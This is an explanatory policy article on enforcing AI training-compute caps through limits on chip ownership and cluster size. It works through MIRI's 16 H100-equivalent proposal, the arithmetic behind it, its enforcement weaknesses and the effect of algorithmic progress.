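# Limits on AI Cluster Size and Chip Ownership as a Way to Enforce Training Caps

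## Why a training cap might be enforced through hardware

A training cap is a legal limit on the total computation used to train one AI model. Several proposals to halt or restrict advanced AI include such a cap, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable and nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. One way to enforce a cap is a chip limit, which bars anyone from owning or networking together more than a set quantity of AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, without registering them or obtaining a license. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to postpone superintelligent AI, sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would fit in two servers. The biggest data centers hold the equivalent of several hundred thousand.

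### What a training run consists of

Training a current AI model means setting its weights, a very long list of numbers. The developer starts from random weights. For each batch of text or other data in turn, a computer compares the model's predictions with the right answers, calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and applies all the changes together. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI training through hardware, described large runs in which hundreds or thousands of chips worked for weeks or months to compute thousands or millions of these updates.

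A training run is all the training done on one model. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods. This includes pre-training, the long first phase on a broad body of data, and later phases such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task.

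The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single pieces of arithmetic on decimal numbers. FLOP is a total. The rating of a chip, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. The two quantities fit together like this:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

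An H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running nonstop, one H100 would need about ten years to do the computation used to train GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It would need about 16,000 years for Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, listed Grok 4 in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

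Epoch AI judges that training runs longer than about nine months are economically sub-optimal, so developers add chips instead of training for longer. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would complete Grok 4's training computation in about two months. These chips have to work on one model together. A large model's weights do not fit into the fast memory on a single chip, so developers split them across many chips, which exchange results at every update. If the links between the chips are slow, expensive hardware sits idle waiting for data. Large runs have therefore depended on fast interconnect, the links that carry data between chips and between servers. Shavit uses the same feature to separate AI chips from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, whose interconnect has much less capacity.

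Chips differ in speed, so any limit on them needs a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, converts other chips by dividing their peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit rate, or a score that multiplies operations by the number of bits in each. The choice usually makes little difference, because a chip's peak speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long. All these figures come from chip specifications, and actual performance can differ.

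### Why the computation is hard to check directly

A training cap is difficult to enforce by inspecting finished models, because they contain no record of whether they broke it. A model's file shows how many weights it has, but not how many updates produced them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed procedures by which a trainer could convince an inspector of the data and the amount of computation used to produce a given set of weights. In their experiments the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. But they work only if someone submits the model, and a developer who had broken the cap would simply hide it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes having the hardware keep the records. A secure processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, and an auditor could trace the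 receipts back to the random starting weights and add up the computation they record. That would work only if the processors had kept records from the start of the run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one version of such hardware could be ready within two years and then added to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on governance mechanisms built into chips.

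*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* is more optimistic, and lists the possibility of outside verification after training among the advantages of using compute as a legal measure. Besides hardware of the kind just described, it suggests using reports from developers and cloud providers, and the chip-hours those providers already bill to customers. Such records should work well for checking a company that rents its chips from a provider with no reason to lie, but would do little to check a developer or government that owns its chips.

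Even an honest developer has to decide which computation to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found no standardized way to measure a model's training computation. It gave reasons for counting only pre-training, one being that many developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

It is also hard to tell whether a developer is obeying a cap by watching it work. Shavit points out that permitted and forbidden training need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and outsiders have no straightforward way to tell which kind of job is running. A data center's size is a poor guide to the size of the runs inside it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated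 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. The same chips could instead spend the month on a single run 23 times the size.

Code and data are files, which anyone can copy or hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained weights are files too, so once an illegal run has finished, its owner can copy the model undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. Enforcement that starts after the run therefore comes too late to do much good.

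### What makes chips easier to control

Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and their speed is listed on the specification sheet. Each can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off other users by disconnecting it. Large clusters are also hard to overlook. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. By mid-2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had reached about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimated its capital costs at $35 billion.

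A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few private individuals own that many, so a limit at that level should affect almost no one, which is part of its appeal.

The supply chain for AI chips is also extremely narrow. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, still manufactured almost all AI chips in November 2026. TSMC in turn relies on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center graphics chips above 90 percent in early 2024, but Google's TPUs now matter a great deal too. An entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter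 of 2026 alone at 2 million H100-equivalents. Entering the market is still hard. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* reports that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees. The main challenge to this concentration comes from China, where Huawei has built a data center at Horinger around its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 7 percent of that of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

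Because so few companies make the chips, governments could record them as they leave the factory and track them afterward. Governments have no comparable way to track algorithms or data.

### How a chip limit would enforce the cap

If the law caps total training FLOP and limits unregistered clusters to a small number of chips, a violator using such a cluster can exceed the cap only by training for longer. If the chip limit is low enough, this takes impractically long. In MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would need two years under realistic but favorable conditions to reach the level at which training is banned outright.

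With a chip limit, authorities would not need to know what anyone does with a handful of chips. They could concentrate on larger groups of chips, whose owners would have to declare them and let inspectors examine how they are used. Shavit had already noticed that unmonitored chips set a minimum size of training run that any monitoring scheme can detect. A chip limit sets that minimum deliberately, and it can do so with existing chips.

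The limit can apply to networking or to ownership. A networking limit restricts how many chips can work together on one job, so people can still own many chips for unconnected purposes. Sastry and colleagues suggest building it into the hardware, so that a chip would exchange data at full speed with a pre-authorized group and only very slowly with anything else, though they stress that such mechanisms are unproven. Without special hardware, an owner can get around the limit by changing the cabling after an inspection. An ownership limit restricts how many chips one person or organization holds, whether or not the chips are connected. Sales records make it easier to check, but it also covers a dealer with unsold stock or a university whose departments each bought a few chips. MIRI's draft combines elements of both, covering chips in the same place as well as chips that operate together.

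### What has to be true for this to work

Enforcing a training cap through hardware works only if the limit on chips is low enough, the authorities can find the chips, and nobody can secretly combine small groups of them.

Whether a limit on chips is low enough depends on the training cap it is meant to enforce. Shavit estimated how many H100s, running perfectly for a year, would reproduce the computation used to train well-known models: 10 for GPT-3, 19 for DeepMind's Chinchilla and 82 for Google's PaLM. A limit of 16 would therefore not have stopped someone willing to wait from training GPT-3. The right limit also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, which is why their draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

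Chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, so a limit of 16 is well within the range that worries them. Concentrated ownership makes most of the stock easier to find. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 29 percent is about four million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends much more on the absolute number of unmonitored chips than on their share of the total.

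The most serious weakness is probably that small groups of chips could be combined. Dividing 15 million H100-equivalents into groups of 16 would produce more than 900,000 groups, each of them lawful. Slow links between sites have so far made it inefficient to train one large model across many of them, but this is an engineering problem that companies have their own reasons to solve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than a company could easily secure in one location, and that this would push developers toward training across several sites. If they succeed, a violator could use the same methods.

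Anyone who wanted to turn the idea into law would have to derive the number of chips allowed from the training cap, define a cluster in a way that owners cannot sidestep by moving cables or splitting up their holdings, and rate new chips as they come out, including consumer hardware, which grows more powerful every year. They would need a register of the millions of chips already sold and a licensing system for the large data centers that would keep operating. To stop people from combining chips beyond the allowed number, they would need technical limits on how many chips can work together, or some way to detect training spread over many small sites. They would also have to avoid placing heavy burdens on universities, small firms and hobbyists who have ordinary uses for a few fast chips.

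## The limits that have been proposed

Most published proposals for a chip limit come from people connected to MIRI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, suggested a limit of about eight chips in a book published in September 2025. That November, MIRI researchers published their draft agreement, which sets the limit at 16. Other plans to halt or slow AI development cap the computation used in training without specifying how many chips a person or small firm may keep.

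### From eight chips to 16

In 2023 Yudkowsky asked governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold (graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the type of chip that includes the H100). He did not say how many chips a person could keep, but he and Soares suggested a number in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs in places where observers from several treaty powers could monitor it. They write that the safest bet is a low threshold, "say, at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024", and that keeping nine unmonitored should be illegal.

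An owner could lawfully have nine chips, or nine thousand, provided they were kept where the authority could monitor them. The limit of eight is an example, chosen without calculating how much computing power is dangerous. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the book's website, defends that choice. It argues that if the limit is too low, a few people who could otherwise spend at least $270,000 on nine H100s make slower progress on interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. Because the second outcome is so much worse, it concludes that there is no need to find out exactly how large a data center can get before it becomes risky.

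This explains why a limit might err on the low side, but the same reasoning would support four chips, or one, as well as eight. Some other consideration has to keep the limit from falling to zero, and the obvious candidates are the burden on ordinary users and the difficulty of enforcement.

The book's website also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. The draft acknowledges that this is twice the figure the book treats as clearly safe, but considers it probably still safe for some time. To cover any make of chip, the treaty adds up computing capacity instead of counting chips of a particular generation, as the book does. It also applies to chips that are in the same place, share fast links or work on one job together, whereas the book's website refers to chips that individuals own. Someone with ten H100s at home and ten in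 an office across town would break a limit of eight per owner but would probably comply with the treaty, as long as the two groups stayed unconnected and did not come from splitting up a larger cluster.

MIRI's agreement uses the same number and definition. MIRI's *New Report*, the post that announced the agreement, describes the rule more simply as a cap on the chips in any one unmonitored facility.

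### Who would run the limit

The two drafts share much of their wording but differ over who holds power. The *Tentative Draft* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, much like the bodies that oversee the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Every member country would have one vote in the agency's conference. A 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, would decide most questions by majority.

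Scher and colleagues instead put the United States and China in charge, through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Other countries can join the coalition, and the council may later admit some of them as members. Scher and colleagues favor this design because most frontier AI development happens in these two countries, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to consent to a change. Neither government would trust the other to comply, so each would also use its own intelligence services to check.

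A permanent staff, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would do the day-to-day work. The council would appoint its Director-General for a four-year term. The CTB would track chips, coordinate inspections, test new models and propose changes to the technical rules, including how large a cluster must be to count as covered. Either council member could veto its decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change the chip limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

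A lower limit would therefore last only if both Washington and Beijing agreed to it. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a majority of the 15 council members could keep the same change in force even if either government objected. MIRI's version is probably easier for the two powers to accept, but worse at adjusting the limit when they disagree. That could matter a good deal, because algorithms sometimes improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, 16 chips could do the work of about 115, and the two governments would have thirty days to agree on a response.

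### The two training thresholds

The chip limit is meant to enforce two thresholds on training. Below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over the training code, give the CTB supervised access to the data, estimate the total FLOP and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the CTB can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. The *Tentative Draft* is more lenient about approval. If the agency has not replied within 30 days, the developer may go ahead unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

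Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP, though the CTB could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. No agreement could stop people from running those models, so the lower cap is meant to prevent large modifications to them.

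They set the Strict Threshold slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They wanted a level at which they do not expect models to be dangerous, with some margin for better algorithms. The cap is about 500 times smaller than the training run for Grok 4, the largest known.

Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (a "covered chip cluster" in the draft) would have 120 days to get it into a declared facility. The owner would keep the chips. A large data center could stay where it is, while the owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would then check continuously that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If the CTB decided that the available methods could not verify this, the chips would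 have to stay off.

### MIRI's reasons for 16

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and about two years to reach the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that people with undeclared chips could therefore do some training that should have had approval, but would find banned training impractical. They think that whatever 16 chips can train in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk. This judgment relies on algorithms staying roughly as they were in 2025.

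Another reason is that the limit would have little effect on ordinary owners, since nobody would cross it by accident with a few old gaming consoles. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the limit and the training thresholds unchanged and adds that 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. The limit is therefore close to what some academic users have, though it spares nearly all households.

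Enforcement is another reason for a higher limit, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 chips partly because lower limits look increasingly infeasible. They still expect that the limit might have to fall, for example to 8, and they leave that decision to the CTB. If algorithms improve enough to make 16 chips dangerous, the limit will have to fall into the range where inspectors are least likely to find violators.

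### Caps that leave small holdings alone

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap has the same goal but sets no chip limit. It would also ban developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, and would have governments regulate those above 10^21. Countries would agree to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft does not define how many chips count as large. It leaves the inspection rules and the agency that would apply them to later negotiation. Others have called for an indefinite hard limit on training computation, or for an international organization that would concentrate most frontier computing in a few monitored facilities.

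Whether such a plan needs a limit on small holdings depends mostly on how low its training cap is. At a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need about 10,000 H100s running at full speed for four months, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. At 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in 12 days. A plan with a cap as low as MIRI's therefore has to deal with clusters that are much easier to hide.

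| Proposal | Chip limit | What counts toward it | Above the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Eight top GPUs from 2024, as an example | Chips that someone keeps | Illegal unless monitored | An international authority |
| *Tentative Draft* | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place, on fast links or sharing a job | Declared, inspected facility | Agency open to all countries, with a 15-member council |
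| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | Same as the *Tentative Draft* | Declared, inspected facility | US and China, through the CTB |
| Earlier global compute cap treaty | None | Large concentrations of hardware, undefined | Countries report amounts and locations | Agency still to be negotiated |

### Too strict or too lax

In *Book Review*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, the reviewer called the book's remedies draconian and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares spend too little time explaining why policymakers should choose them over other measures. In *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Collier reported that more mainstream AI safety organizations consider such policies impossible to implement and, if implemented, ruinous for the world economy.

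MIRI's answer to the economic objection is that, under its agreement, data centers could keep running existing models and factories could keep making chips under monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and forgo the benefits of more capable AI. But very little of that damage would come from the 16-chip limit. Companies are building data centers because they expect better models, and a training cap 500 times below the largest existing run would end that expectation whether the chip limit were 16 or 1,000. The economic objection is therefore a serious argument against the training cap but a fairly weak one against the chip limit, which falls mainly on universities and small firms.

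Collier also argues, more basically, that the chip proposals follow from two very specific beliefs. The first is that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. The second is that this AI's ability to improve its own code will make the amount of hardware largely irrelevant. Many people who work on AI safety instead expect slower progress and several competing systems, which would leave time to notice and correct problems.

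Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would also help with other risks, including misuse and mass unemployment, so people may support one without sharing MIRI's fears about misaligned AI. That is a decent argument for some kind of halt, but a much weaker one for a limit of 16 chips. The case for a limit that low depends on thinking that a single violation could end the world. If it couldn't, governments could tolerate some small illegal clusters and set a limit in the hundreds or thousands, which would be far easier to enforce.

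The opposite objection is that the agreement is too permissive because it lets AI chips exist at all. A country that abandoned it would still have its data centers and might build a prohibited system before anyone could intervene. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the point and say they traded some safety for political viability. They are optimistic that good verification would be enough if governments were willing to act on violations. They also mention banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring the factories proved infeasible.

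### Political will

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe that leaders who understood the risk would act, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or other hazardous industries. MIRI adds that many policies gain support suddenly, and suggests that a near miss, a popular movement or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers might build support for a halt.

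This is true of policies in general, but it gives little reason to expect the change in this case. The arms control agreements that Scher and colleagues cite are better evidence. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, and under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads. So rivals have sometimes accepted limits well below what they already had. But those governments owned the ships and warheads, whereas private companies own most AI chips, and a limit of 16 would apply even to university departments.

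MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In its staged version, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their domestic AI hardware. They then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next, they negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them. Only then do they conclude the full agreement and bring in other countries.

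The staged path would impose a binding limit on small clusters only near the end, and chips would keep accumulating in the meantime. MIRI itself warns that delay lets hardware spread and makes an agreement harder to verify. Tracking chips domestically from the first stage would help, since governments would at least know where the newer ones had gone.

### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Many people therefore object that a halt would penalize cautious developers by letting reckless ones take the lead.

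MIRI responded in a separate post, acknowledging the problem. A country outside the agreement could keep improving chips and algorithms, which would shrink the cluster needed to build something dangerous. It could attract researchers who wanted to escape the restrictions, or host secret projects for governments that had signed. Its companies could undercut firms that paid the costs of compliance. Even harmless countries outside the agreement would need monitoring, and the expense might deter small countries from joining in the early years.

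MIRI's main reply is that outsiders would lack chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step in making advanced chips, and would sell neither the chips nor the manufacturing equipment to non-members. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and monitoring inside the coalition would keep outsiders from doing prohibited work on rented machines. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help. Countries that refused to join would face trade restrictions and bans on their AI services. If one of them seemed to be moving toward superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling the hardware, with military action as a last resort.

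Taiwan needs special handling because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its legal status might keep it from signing an agreement. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. They propose something similar for AI.

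Chip denial is a good approach for most countries, which have few AI chips and no way to make them. It is weaker against a country that already had a few thousand when the agreement began, or that smuggled them in. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a cluster of 1,000 chips even with help from local authorities, which a hostile country would not give. Running at full speed, those 1,000 chips would pass the Strict Threshold in less than two weeks.

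MIRI also cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered crippling sanctions, as an example of how the world deals with holdouts, but North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty failed to stop several countries from getting them, and say that even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence. By that standard, the sanctions on North Korea are a poor model, and the plan depends much more on keeping chips out of such countries and on members' willingness to use force.

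The same is true of members that decide to leave. Both drafts require a departing country to give 12 months' notice. The *Tentative Draft* also requires it to hand over its covered clusters and chip-making equipment during that time or make them permanently inoperable. A government leaving for an unrelated reason might comply, but one leaving to build a prohibited system would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and the other members would then have to decide whether to take them by force.

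## Working out the number of chips from the training cap

The number of chips that a limit should allow comes from rearranging the formula for the size of a training run:

chips = training cap ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time allowed)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, and the time allowed is the longest a violator might plausibly keep one training run going. Nvidia publishes the H100's speed, and engineers can measure utilization. The cap and the time allowed are judgments, and they cause most of the disagreement over the number of chips.

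### How MIRI gets to 16

An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at 1,980 trillion operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then achieve:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, reaching the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes 100 times as long, or two years.

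The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters because the draft counts FLOP as either the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full. Switching to shorter numbers doesn't allow more operations under the cap, but it does let a violator reach the cap sooner. The table gives the time 16 H100s would need under other assumptions.

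| Arithmetic and utilization | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 100 percent | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1.0 year |
| 8-bit, 70 percent | 5.2 days | 52 days | 1.4 years |
| 8-bit, 50 percent (MIRI's case) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2.0 years |
| 8-bit, 30 percent | 12 days | 122 days | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit, 50 percent | 15 days | 146 days | 4.0 years |
| 16-bit, 30 percent | 24 days | 244 days | 6.7 years |

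No real training run reaches 100 percent utilization, but a violator might do better than 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* found utilization estimates for only 22 models, and these rose slightly over time, by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Four more years of that growth would raise utilization from 50 percent to 73 percent. Sixteen chips in two servers probably also lose less time to communication than thousands of chips in a large data center.

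These assumptions change the answer by a factor of about four. If the aim is to keep a violator from reaching 10^24 FLOP within two years, the formula gives 32 chips for 16-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization and 8 chips for 8-bit arithmetic at 100 percent utilization.

The cap affects the number of chips much more. MIRI's method would allow one chip if the dangerous level of training were 10^23 FLOP, and 160 if it were 10^25. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next piece of text falls as training grows, but they can't reliably tell from that error what the model can do. The prediction also assumes fixed algorithms and data, and both are changing quickly. MIRI calls its cap a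 gamble and sets it low for that reason.

### What the limit does not enforce

The two-year figure applies only to the Strict Threshold. The limit on post-training, the further training of existing models, is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach it in 73 days, a figure Scher and colleagues do not calculate. In two years, the same chips could do ten times the permitted amount of post-training.

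Developers already train for months at a time, so a 73-day run would not be unusual. To make the post-training limit as hard to reach as the Strict Threshold, the rules would have to allow only 1.6 chips, or in practice one. The equivalent for the Monitored Threshold is 0.16 chips.

This gap is bigger than it looks, because a small amount of post-training can make a model much more capable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of research on software improvements, lists one estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. Another entry gives early reasoning models roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on hard science and mathematics tests. A violator who downloaded DeepSeek-V3 and trained it for another 10^23 FLOP would add about 3 percent to its original training computation, but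 could use all of the added computation for techniques like these.

The chip limit therefore does almost nothing to enforce the post-training limit, which would have to depend on the legal ban itself, informants, and the restrictions on research into better methods.

### How long a violator would keep training

MIRI argues that a 730-day training run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it. But MIRI also says that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit a cluster that the law exempts. The length of the run would therefore help mainly by giving the authorities more time to get a tip.

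There is also an economic reason to expect shorter runs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a developer should train if the aim is to do as much computation as possible by a fixed deadline. Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. A developer who buys chips at time S for a deadline D gets a total of

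H(S) × (D − S)

where H(S) is the speed that the budget buys at time S. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives D − S = 1/g. In other words, when the run is 1/g years long, the gain from waiting another day exactly offsets the loss of one day's training.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates are added to the rate for hardware:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

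T is the length, in years, of the longest worthwhile run, and the three rates are for hardware, software and investment. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a threefold yearly improvement enters as ln 3, or about 1.10.

Rahman (2026) applied the formula to current conditions and to a halt in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Hardware has recently improved 1.37× a year and algorithms 3×, while spending on the largest training runs has grown 3.5×. The logarithms of these factors add up to 2.67, which gives a run of about 4.5 months. For the halt, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumed yearly growth of 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for investment. The logarithms then add up to 0.49, which lengthens the run to 740 days.

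So for a halt that slows progress without stopping it, the formula gives almost exactly the two years in MIRI's calculation. The next table shows how many H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in each run length, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization.

| Growth assumed | Longest worthwhile run | H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rates for hardware, software and investment | 4.5 months | 85 |
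| Recent rates for hardware and software only | 8.6 months | 45 |
| Rahman's rates for a halt | 740 days | 16 |
| Rahman's software rate only | 2.5 years | 13 |

The 8.6 months is Epoch AI's updated estimate. It leaves out investment because developers can probably add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, so a growing budget is no reason to delay starting. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months corresponds to 63 to 27 chips.

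The last row probably best describes a violator under a chip limit. Someone who may hold only 16 H100-equivalents cannot use a bigger budget to buy more, and faster chips would use up more of the allowance, so the only reason to wait is better algorithms. A run of about two and a half years is then worthwhile, and in that time 16 chips would exceed the Strict Threshold by more than 20 percent.

The formula was built for companies competing to have the best model on a given date, but a violator may have other aims. Someone who wants a model that nobody else is allowed to build may not mind that a later run could have done the job more cheaply. However, Rahman points out that whistleblowers and investigators have more chances to catch a longer operation. Hardware failures would be a minor problem. Sevilla and colleagues note that failures kept Meta from training continuously for more than one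 or two days on a cluster of 128 servers. At the same failure rate per server, two servers would run for two to four months between interruptions.

The formula also implies that the better a halt works, the longer it makes sense to train. If research restrictions stopped software progress completely and Rahman's other rates stayed the same, the longest worthwhile run would be about 11 years, and three chips could reach the cap. Few people would wait that long, and Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at a few years. But a violator willing to train for five years would need only six or seven chips. If the research ban succeeds, MIRI's limit of 16 chips is therefore less cautious than it seems.

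### Algorithmic progress

If the research ban fails, better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the cap and the chip limit will both have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a limit equivalent to 16 chips today would fall to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two and less than 1 after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

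Threefold may be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability on a standard index, it fitted a line through the models that had set successive records for reaching that level with the least training computation. The computation needed fell by a median of 16× a year, or 60× in an average weighted by the researcher's judgment. Epoch AI's best guess after reviewing the research is about 10× a year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three separate, lower estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year.

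| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 2 years | Falls below one chip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Rahman's assumption for a halt) | 11 | 7 | 6.8 years |
| 3× (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 5 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| 60× (MIRI's highest estimate) | 0.3 | less than 0.01 | 8 months |

The highest estimates deserve some skepticism. Epoch AI warns that fitting lines to a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the training computation, which would imply a more than 200-million-fold improvement per year. Developers can also train models to do well on the tests that define the capability levels.

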